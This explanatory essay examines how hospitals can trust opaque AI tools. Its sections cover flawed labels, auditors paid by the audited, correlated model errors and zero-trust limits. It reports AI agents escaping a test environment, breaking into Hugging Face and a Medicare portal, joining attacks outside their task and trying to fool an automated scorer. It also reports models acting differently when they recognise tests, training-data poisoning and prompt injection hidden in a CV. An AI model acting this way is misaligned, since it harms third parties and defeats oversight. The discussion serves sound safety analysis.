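Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major US hospital evaluating five AI tools. All five had high scores on standard accuracy measures, and qualified experts had supplied the labels. None met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice. When the managers looked for the reason, they began to question the labels.

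The researchers explain the problem by distinguishing know-what from know-how. A label records an expert's conclusion, such as "malignant", but not how experts deal with uncertainty in their daily work, for example by looking at earlier images or the patient's history. A label made without that work may be a poorer judgement than the same expert would give in the clinic. The tool learns to reproduce that judgement, and its score measures how well it does so.

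Suppose a classifier agrees with the labels on 95 scans out of 100, but 10 of the labels are wrong. The classifier is right on 95 scans if all five disagreements fall on wrong labels, but on only 85 if they all fall on correct labels, because it has then also repeated all 10 labelling errors. The reported accuracy is 95% either way, and the manager could not find out which case she is in by testing the classifier on more scans with the same kind of labels.

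Expert labels are sometimes the best available, and a failed trial does not prove that they were to blame, because the hospital's patients or equipment may also have differed from the supplier's. The narrower practical lesson from the five tools is that a buyer should find out who made the labels, what information those people had, and how often they disagreed. She can do this without access to the inside of the model. An auditor who only recalculates the supplier's score from the supplier's labels will miss any errors in the labels themselves.

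### What today's guardians can inspect

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities wider formal powers than any other current arrangement. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how they built and tested the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Authorities can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing, and under stricter conditions the source code. Deployers' duties include keeping the system's logs and assigning competent people to oversee it.

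An authority may have the right to inspect a system without ever having done so. For many of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, suppliers assess their own compliance. AI in products that already need an outside check, including many medical devices, goes to a "notified body", a certification organisation that the manufacturer selects and pays. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, dates that the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European hospital has to rely on older medical device law and its own contract.

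American arrangements for the companies that build the most capable models are newer and rely more on promises. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Such evaluators could in principle see what no customer sees, including unreleased models and tests that went badly. How much they can vouch for depends on the terms. An evaluator who can see everything but needs permission to publish anything can warn the company's managers about problems but may give the public little evidence.

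Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Signing still has some value as a public commitment, because a company that breaks it has to explain why. But the accord is a weak institution in Bachmann and Inkpen's terms, because trust based on a rule depends on people expecting consequences for breaking it.

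California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report their misconduct. Enrolment does not involve inspecting any models. A buyer could use the register to check that an auditor exists and has enrolled, and over time it might show which auditors attract complaints. But a buyer who takes enrolment as proof of competence could be misled.

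The evaluators and the accord would affect the radiology department only indirectly. The company that made its classifier has probably not signed the accord, although the company behind the reporting agent's language model may have. An evaluator's favourable report on that language model would be little evidence that the agent fetches the right patient's scan.

### Auditors paid by the audited

The obvious objection to most of these arrangements is that the audited company chooses, admits or pays the auditor. Shapiro described how, in accountancy, a single client could provide half or more of a firm's revenue, and a damning report usually ended the relationship. Many firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited, so they had more than the audit fee to lose. Competition for clients puts even honest auditors under pressure to apply softer standards. She also noted that companies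 had begun to structure their deals to meet bond-rating firms' demands, and so got the ratings they needed.

One remedy is for customers to pay the guardians. Shapiro mentioned a bond-rating firm that charged investors, and consumer organisations that test products for their members. Hospitals could similarly share the cost of testing diagnostic models. But guardians who work for customers rarely get inside the company, so they have to infer what they can from outside. They could measure how often a classifier is wrong, as the Michigan researchers did with the sepsis model, but they might never learn that the supplier had discarded an unfavourable test.

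Evaluators therefore face a trade-off between access and independence, and those embedded in a company are a clear example. Defenders of self-regulation, whom Shapiro cites, point out that inspectors inside a company are there all the time, know its particular risks and hear things that employees would not tell an outsider. That closeness can also lead them to adopt the company's view. Rotating the evaluators would help, but would sacrifice some of the knowledge that made them useful.

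A second guardian can reduce the problem of trust, rather than only move it, if the two guardians fail for different reasons. Suppose an auditor and a regulator each miss a serious fault 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in only 9% of cases. If both rely on the same validation report from the supplier, they may miss the same faults, and the figure could be close to 30%. Shapiro made the related point that overlapping guardians can catch what one of them lets through, but that where they depend on each other, one failure can set off many. Several certificates are therefore reassuring only if at least some of the certifiers looked at different evidence.

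No arrangement removes the need for trust entirely. Möllering (2005) argues that rules, roles and routines can make trust fairly easy, but that it ultimately depends on a leap of faith. Auditors and regulators don't have to provide certainty, only make deception and carelessness more likely to be discovered. An auditor with something to lose from a false report can do that even if the supplier pays for the audit.

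The manager can act without resolving the regress. She can require the supplier to disclose who paid for each evaluation, what the evaluators were not allowed to see, and whether they could publish an unfavourable result. She can also insist on a contract that lets the hospital test the classifier on its own patients and share the findings with other hospitals. If the supplier refuses to allow sharing, each customer will have to find the same faults on its own.

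## Why a good record is weaker evidence for an opaque system

Suppose the supplier accepts those terms. The hospital tests the classifier and the reporting agent on 3,000 past cases each, and neither makes a serious mistake. The manager concludes that she can trust both products because they have worked so far. People reason this way about lifts and banks, usually with good results, but the reasoning depends on assumptions that are often false for learned models.

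The argument is also more about safety than about security. Safety means protection from accidental harm, as when the classifier misses a tumour because the patient moved, while security means protection from deliberate harm, as when someone plants false information in a patient's file. A long enough record can reveal how often accidents happen, but an attacker can study a system, wait until the hospital depends on it, and then use an input that never came up in the tests.

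### What 3,000 faultless trials prove

Surgeons face the manager's problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

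The rule follows from the probability of n independent trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the system fails with probability p in each trial. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. A system that failed at that rate would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts, so the manager can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

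An agent that serves a chain of hospitals might do 100,000 tasks a month. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would fail 100 times a month, and the faultless test cannot rule out a rate close to 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower. But to lower the highest rate the test leaves possible to one failure a month, the hospitals would need 300,000 faultless trials.

Short records leave even more room for disagreement. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Before the accident,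 NASA had made 24 shuttle launches without a failure. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects*, the official inquiry thought these successes had reinforced NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine use. But even if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

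The rule of three only covers bad luck in the sample. To get from a faultless record to trust in future use, the manager also has to assume that:

- the test cases resemble later use;
- the system stays the same;
- failures are independent of one another;
- nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail;
- the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

### Changed conditions and changed models

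Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, worried that cold would affect the rubber seals between the boosters' segments. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff. Safe returns from warmer launches, however many, were poor evidence about the seals at that temperature.

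Conditions can change for a learned model without anyone noticing, because nobody knows exactly which features of the old conditions it depended on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from some hospitals and tested them at others. In three of five comparisons, accuracy was significantly lower on X-rays from outside hospitals. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the others, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. The manager's test on her own hospital's scans guards against this mistake, but only until the hospital buys a new scanner or starts receiving patients from another district.

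The model itself may also change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI offered under the same name both times. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that such results show a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. That is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that the model had become less capable, but a hospital depends on behaviour. If the reporting agent starts to leave out comparisons with earlier scans, the doctor has to work without them, even if the agent could still make them.

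The tools at Urbanside did not have this problem, because US rules kept them fixed after approval. The reporting agent is more exposed because its supplier rents a language model from another company. An update by that company could alter the drafts even if the supplier and the hospital changed nothing, and the 3,000 trials would then be evidence about an earlier version. A contract can require the supplier to name the version in use and announce any change in advance, so that the department can repeat its test.

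### One model in many organisations

A supplier with many customers can offer a much longer record than any one hospital could collect. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model for a year and none has a serious failure. If each hospital had a 1% chance of failure every month, and failures were independent, the chance of such a year would be less than 1 in 100,000. The record would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But if each failure came from a fault in the shared model and affected all the hospitals at once, the chance would be 89%. The supplier can advertise 1,200 hospital-months without a failure either way, but if the hospitals fail together, these amount to only 12 independent observations.

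In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They call this monoculture, after farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone and no sudden shock occurs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their concern as the shared model's errors becoming perfectly correlated across institutions. In radiology the correlation would be weaker, since hospitals see different patients and set different thresholds.

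Running several copies of a model adds little for the same reason. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which ten copies of one language model made forecasts. The average correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.68. By a standard formula, ten such forecasters are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. If a hospital has a second copy of the agent review the first copy's drafts, the second will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

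Buying the second opinion from another company helps less than one would hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

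Shared errors can also inflate a system's record. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that the grading models overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves.

Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much monoculture a researcher finds depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Some wrong answers are tempting to any reader, so two unrelated models might well agree on them more than a third of the time. The same problem affects a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which twenty firms each picked a language model at random and used it to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview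 anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But twenty excellent recruiters working independently would also turn down many of the same unqualified people. It is therefore hard to say whether models agree too much, but the hospital can avoid that question by counting how often two particular tools miss the same tumours in its own scans.

### Hidden instructions and tampered data

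None of the past letters in the hospital's test contained hidden instructions to the reporting agent. The agent reads referral letters from outside the hospital, so someone could hide an instruction in one, an attack that security specialists call indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's model approves it.

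The weakness arises because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one text, then predicts what comes next. It has no built-in way to separate the operator's instructions from instructions contained in the material. Developers can make an attack harder by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions or by marking outside material as such. Filters that block known phrases are less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C concludes that organisations may never be able to eliminate the risk, and advises them to be wary of any product advertised as stopping it.

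A failure rate is a poor measure of this kind of harm. If one letter in a million contains a hidden instruction that works, the agent's record will look excellent, but whoever wrote that letter can send it again to every hospital that uses the same agent.

Attackers can also interfere earlier, by tampering with a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden flaw. The number needed was nearly the same for the smallest models they trained and for one more than twenty times larger. The altered models worked normally until a particular phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish. A test that never included the phrase would not have revealed the flaw, however many cases it covered. The researchers chose a harmless effect and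 their models were small by current standards, so it is unclear how easily someone could plant a dangerous flaw in a leading model. But a hospital whose supplier rents a language model from another company cannot examine the training data, so it has no practical way to look for such a flaw.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike most machines, some language models can tell whether anyone is testing them. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI published a study of what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%.

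Some of this drop may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers changed how aware of this the models were, the models took fewer covert actions if they recognised the test and more if they did not. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report by over 100 experts, some models can distinguish evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

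Apollo Research and OpenAI designed their tests to provoke misconduct, so 13% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaved in ordinary use. The problem hardly arises for the scan classifier, which receives only an image, but it does arise for the reporting agent, which may easily recognise a test with invented patients, tidy files and no other activity on the network. The department would learn more by mixing test cases into an ordinary day's work, with someone checking the results before they reach a patient.

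### What inspection can add to a record

Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's seals on flights before the Challenger disaster, but NASA kept flying because the shuttles had come back. The blog post *Feynman's Challenger appendix* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He wrote that past survival was no guarantee unless the danger "is completely understood". Nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say what conditions would make it fatal.

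Understanding how a system works matters because it lets people predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. An engineer who reads a rule that flags patients with a temperature above 38 degrees knows what it will do with every future patient, and a few trials near the threshold will confirm it. Three thousand trials of an opaque learned model are evidence only about the inputs tried and an unknown range of similar ones.

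Database software is a more realistic comparison. For years, attackers got into websites by typing commands into boxes meant for names or search terms, a technique called SQL injection. Programmers fixed this by making the database treat anything entered in these boxes as data. The fix works even for inputs that no tester imagined, because engineers can see how the database handles all of them. David C maintains that language models have no equivalent separation between commands and data to enforce. Better explanations of individual outputs would not create one, so this weakness would remain even if the models became easier to understand.

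Even when software is written in readable code, people can inspect it only if they have access. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and Contag and colleagues (2017) later identified the test-detecting logic in the engine software. If an AI agent behaved differently in tests, researchers could likewise measure its behaviour in ordinary use, but there might be no identifiable lines of code responsible for the difference.

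Opaque systems differ from ordinary software in degree. Ordinary programs can run to millions of lines that no one person understands, and organisations rely on records for those as well. Some suppliers of learned models can also partly explain them, for example by listing the features that influence a score. But where inspection can add little, organisations have to rely almost entirely on the record, so the conditions under which it was collected matter more.

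### Distrust that keeps people safe

Industries such as offshore gas have long worked with equipment whose next failure may not resemble the last. Many safety professionals there assume that trust among staff is good for safety and distrust is bad. Conchie and Donald (2008), in *The functions and development of safety-specific trust and distrust*, tested this assumption against earlier research and interviews. They concluded that both attitudes have positive and negative functions, and that good safety requires both. Trust encourages people to talk openly, for instance about their own mistakes. Some distrust can also prompt a worker to check that the last shift closed a valve.

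One person can hold both attitudes, as McGrath and colleagues' test of a trust questionnaire also suggested. *Explicit and implicit trust within safety culture* (2006) reports an unexpected positive relationship between indirect measures of the two.

The idea that distrust can be useful deserves stronger numerical evidence than it has. *The role of distrust in offshore safety performance* reports a survey of 203 UK offshore gas workers in which distrust predicted safety performance better than trust did. This makes distrust worth measuring, but it does not prove that distrust prevents accidents. Workers on a badly run installation probably have more accidents and more reason to distrust those in charge.

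Vaughan's work on NASA explains how such wariness fades. At first, engineers treated damage to the seals as a deviation from the design. They made a repair, the next flight came back with less damage or none, and they concluded that they understood the problem. After enough flights, they took the damage itself as a sign that the shuttle was performing as expected. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine reports that she expected to find managers knowingly breaking the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams for information, so each review passed on the judgement that the damage was acceptable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from loose foam in much the same way.

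Shortcuts can become normal in the same way. A doctor with a long queue signs one of the agent's drafts without opening the original scan. No harm follows, or none that she hears of, and within a few months nobody in the department opens the scans. The good record was partly the doctors' work, because they had corrected drafts before anyone acted on them. Once they stop checking, the hospital no longer has the combination of agent and doctor that produced the record. The agent's mistakes also leave less evidence than a scorched seal, which engineers could inspect after each flight.

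AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, recommends Vaughan's book to people in hospitals, where staff may likewise explain away an unwelcome test result. Vaughan advises changing the organisation, not only the people. The Challenger inquiry called for a safety office with its own funding and authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. In the hospital, whoever audits a sample of signed drafts should not report to the manager whose budget depends on how fast the drafts go out.

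### Removing implicit trust

Computer security specialists start from a harsher assumption, that an attacker is already inside the network. Older networks had strong outer defences but let anyone inside move freely. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain why this failed in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff now work from home and use outside services, so the network has no single boundary to defend, and an intruder who gets in can move around unhindered.

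Under zero trust, a user or program gets no access merely because it is on the organisation's network or belongs to the organisation. The system checks identity and permission before each session and grants only the access the task requires. Despite its name, zero trust removes only implicit trust, meaning trust that nobody decided to grant. The organisation still has to trust the software that makes these checks, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of that software among the threats.

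For the reporting agent, the principle limits the harm a mistake or an attack can do, whatever caused it. The agent could read only the scans of the patient whose report it is drafting. It could propose an appointment, but ordinary software would refuse any command to cancel one. David C recommends fixed safeguards like these over relying on the model to recognise hostile text. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a letter from an outside clinic should not be able to cancel the hospital's appointments, because the clinic cannot cancel them.

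These limits suit opaque systems because they don't depend on the agent's record or on anyone being able to explain its behaviour. But they must be set correctly, and in some of the incidents of 2026, agents got out of environments that their developers had believed were closed. Logs of what the agent tried to do are therefore also part of the defence. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of refused commands may be the first sign of an attack.

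Access limits do not affect the content of a permitted action. An agent with exactly the right permissions can still write that a tumour is a harmless shadow. To catch errors of that kind, the department still depends on its doctors having the time and willingness to check.

### What the limits cost

Managers can object that this much checking takes away most of what they paid for. An agent that has to ask before every step saves little work, and a doctor who checks every line of a report might as well write it. Delay can also harm patients. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, as Vaughan acknowledges, and NASA could not have grounded the fleet for each of them. It did stop flights for problems that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. The schedule and budget did not allow a thorough analysis of the ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

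Once someone sets a limit, it applies to every task without taking up a doctor's time. Every check takes time, so the hospital should reserve checks for cases where the likely loss justifies the effort. Suppose 2% of the agent's 100,000 monthly tasks would be hard to undo, such as sending a report to a patient, and approving a task takes a minute. Approving all the tasks would take 1,667 hours a month, but approving only the 2% would take 33. Approving fewer tasks is also safer in one respect, because people who approve thousands of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

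Rose and colleagues advise organisations to introduce zero trust step by step, and expect most to combine it with older defences for some time. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on example systems, which it describes in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. The guide is voluntary, and the working examples do not establish how much a hospital would pay to copy them.

The objection succeeds for some uses. The hospital might save most by letting the agent read letters from any outside clinic and rearrange the appointment book on its own. But that combination of outside text and wide powers is also the most dangerous, and a limit that made it safe would remove the saving. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The department could still have the agent draft the changes and a booking clerk make them.

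## How organisations lost and tried to repair trust after the AI incidents of 2026

Limits on an AI agent protect a hospital only as long as the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment without internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other break-ins were then reported, including one at an Australian government website. OpenAI had to regain the trust of people who had depended on its precautions, most of them without knowing it.

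### Repairing trust after an organisation fails

*Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) describes how an employer might regain its employees' trust after a scandal or disaster. It defines an organisation-level failure as one or more incidents that the organisation's own people cause, by acting or failing to act, and that threaten its legitimacy and could harm its stakeholders. Enron's accounting fraud and the fatal 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery both meet this definition.

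Repair has four stages:

1. **Immediate response.** Leaders promptly acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop whatever they already know to be dangerous. Exxon's "no comment" after its 1989 oil spill damaged its credibility further.
2. **Diagnosis.** Investigators look for causes beyond the people most directly involved, for instance in incentives, culture and supervision. They can report too early as well as too late, because a rushed account may blame the wrong thing.
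3. **Reform.** The organisation apologises for its own part, compensates those it harmed and changes what went wrong.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the changes worked and corrects them.

Trust repair relies on two mechanisms throughout. Distrust regulation uses rules, monitoring and punishment to restrain people from repeating the offence. Trustworthiness demonstration gives others reasons to trust the organisation, through apologies, compensation, competent work and kept promises. An organisation needs both, because an apology doesn't prevent a repeat of the offence and a new control shows little goodwill. Gillespie and Dietz expect controls to be more convincing when the organisation adopts them voluntarily. They also expect repair to fail if its parts contradict each other, as when a company teaches ethics but rewards only employees who hit their targets.

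Gillespie and Dietz drew these propositions from theory, earlier experiments and well-known cases, and did not test the process as a whole. They also wrote about employees, who know far more about an employer than a customer knows about a supplier. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, later studied how a British utility tried to regain its stakeholders' trust after fraud and data manipulation. But a case study of one firm cannot show how much trust would have returned without those efforts.

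### Failures of ability and failures of integrity

People forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty. A competent person can have a bad day, but an incompetent person cannot perform well on demand, so a later success is reassuring. A dishonest person can behave honestly whenever it suits him, so his later good conduct is weak evidence of honesty, while a single lie is strong evidence of dishonesty. Gillespie and Dietz conclude that demonstrations of trustworthiness work better after a failure of ability, and restraints work better after a failure of integrity or benevolence.

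An honest act is stronger evidence of honesty when a dishonest company would be less likely to do the same. Suppose a customer thinks a supplier is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An honest supplier reports a known fault 95% of the time. A dishonest one reports it 80% of the time if the customer is about to find out anyway, but only 20% of the time if it could keep the fault secret. A report therefore raises the customer's estimate that the supplier is honest from 50% to 54% if the customer was about to find out, and to 83% if the supplier could have kept the fault secret.

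Researchers disagree about what a company should say after an integrity failure. Gillespie and Dietz cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which apologies worked better after failures of competence, and denials worked better after failures of integrity. Gillespie and Dietz still reject denial for organisations, because the organisation is at least partly responsible and its employees often know it.

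An AI agent's unauthorised act is hard to place in this scheme. Gillespie and Dietz had in mind people whom the organisation had authorised, instructed or otherwise enabled to act. OpenAI gave its agents tools and switched off some safeguards for the test, but it never told them to attack Hugging Face. The break-in is a matter of ability if it is seen as a failure to contain software. But some agents noted in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, which would be a failure of integrity in an employee.

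Since software cannot answer for its conduct, people have to judge the company behind it, and a company can be poor at containing agents but honest about it. When staff carry on after a warning, they may have misread it, which shows a lack of skill, or understood it and put their research first, which shows a lack of concern for whoever might be harmed. The difference matters because, according to Gillespie and Dietz, a failure damages trust more if it looks deliberate, as when the tyre company Firestone kept quiet about potentially deadly faults.

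### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August, OpenAI dated the first signs to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet see how significant the messages between agents were.

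OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

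If the count starts on 20 July, this response comes close to the first stage of the model. OpenAI acknowledged the failure within a day, stopped the immediate danger and brought in outside investigators. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of its candour. Hugging Face was already investigating and had come across the name of an OpenAI server, so discovery was probably close.

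OpenAI's response looks much worse when counted from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Whether the failure was one of ability or something worse depends on why staff let the June test continue. OpenAI has not publicly settled that question, and said its review of how it handles such warnings was still under way.

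A second account appeared the same day. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

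The two accounts differ about what the agents were after. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy because OpenAI could put the solutions out of reach, but if the agents wanted to fool the scorer, similar behaviour could occur in any task that software grades.

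OpenAI also revised its account as it learned more, for example by adding that agents had used accounts on four outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections like these are not a sign of failure, and that the fault would be to change a claim silently. Issuing dated corrections is a sensible approach, because people need an early statement and an accurate diagnosis takes weeks.

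### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had already broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and retrieved non-public data. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

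| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Victim learned of the break-in | by 16 July, without OpenAI | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

OpenAI's security team found the Medicare incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The incident did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public reports of security flaws. The agency checks that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's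 office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which is a failure of ability. For at least the last 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency, which is harder to attribute to a lack of ability. Because the agency didn't know, it could not repair the portal or look for other intruders during that time.

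OpenAI has a partial defence. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and in August the company was checking its agents' dealings with many organisations. It also reported a break-in that Services Australia had apparently not noticed. By the reasoning in the numerical example, that report is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's prompt admission to Hugging Face.

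But OpenAI acted inconsistently in those weeks. On 26 August it published a long report on one break-in and stressed the importance of sharing what it had learned, while Services Australia still knew nothing about another. OpenAI later emailed the agency about what it called a "security vulnerability". It disclosed that one of its models had read internal files, but an official skimming the email could easily have taken it for a routine tip about the agency's own software.

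OpenAI had apologised by late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which follows the BBC's account, he apologised again and said the company had much to do to rebuild Australians' trust. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and looked for their technical counterparts, which he called inadequate. Gillespie and Dietz expect an apology to work better when the speaker blames his own organisation, as Kwon did. They also consider the actions of the most senior leaders important, and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, pointed out Altman's absence.

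A committee member asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported within days that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it and that people had checked the final text. Kwon had been careful not to rule this out, and using AI to draft an email is not misconduct. But even a small correction can make an apology less effective, because after a failure people watch for further signs of untrustworthiness.

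### Pauses and a cancelled release

Apologies are a way to demonstrate trustworthiness, and OpenAI also limited its own work. Right after the July break-in, it paused some of its most capable models' work in its research computing clusters. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities.

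OpenAI said that the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Gillespie and Dietz cite evidence that people respond better to amends that involve some loss to the offender than to words alone, but only OpenAI knows how much it lost through the delays.

In September another research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that by then the company had barred internet access during such training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. They found unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause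 over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had repaired these weaknesses and that agents had found no trivial way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

This exercise resembles the model's fourth stage, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results. But Gillespie and Dietz warn that trust is much harder to repair after repeated violations than after the first. Customers who thought the August reforms were sufficient had reason to doubt them a month later.

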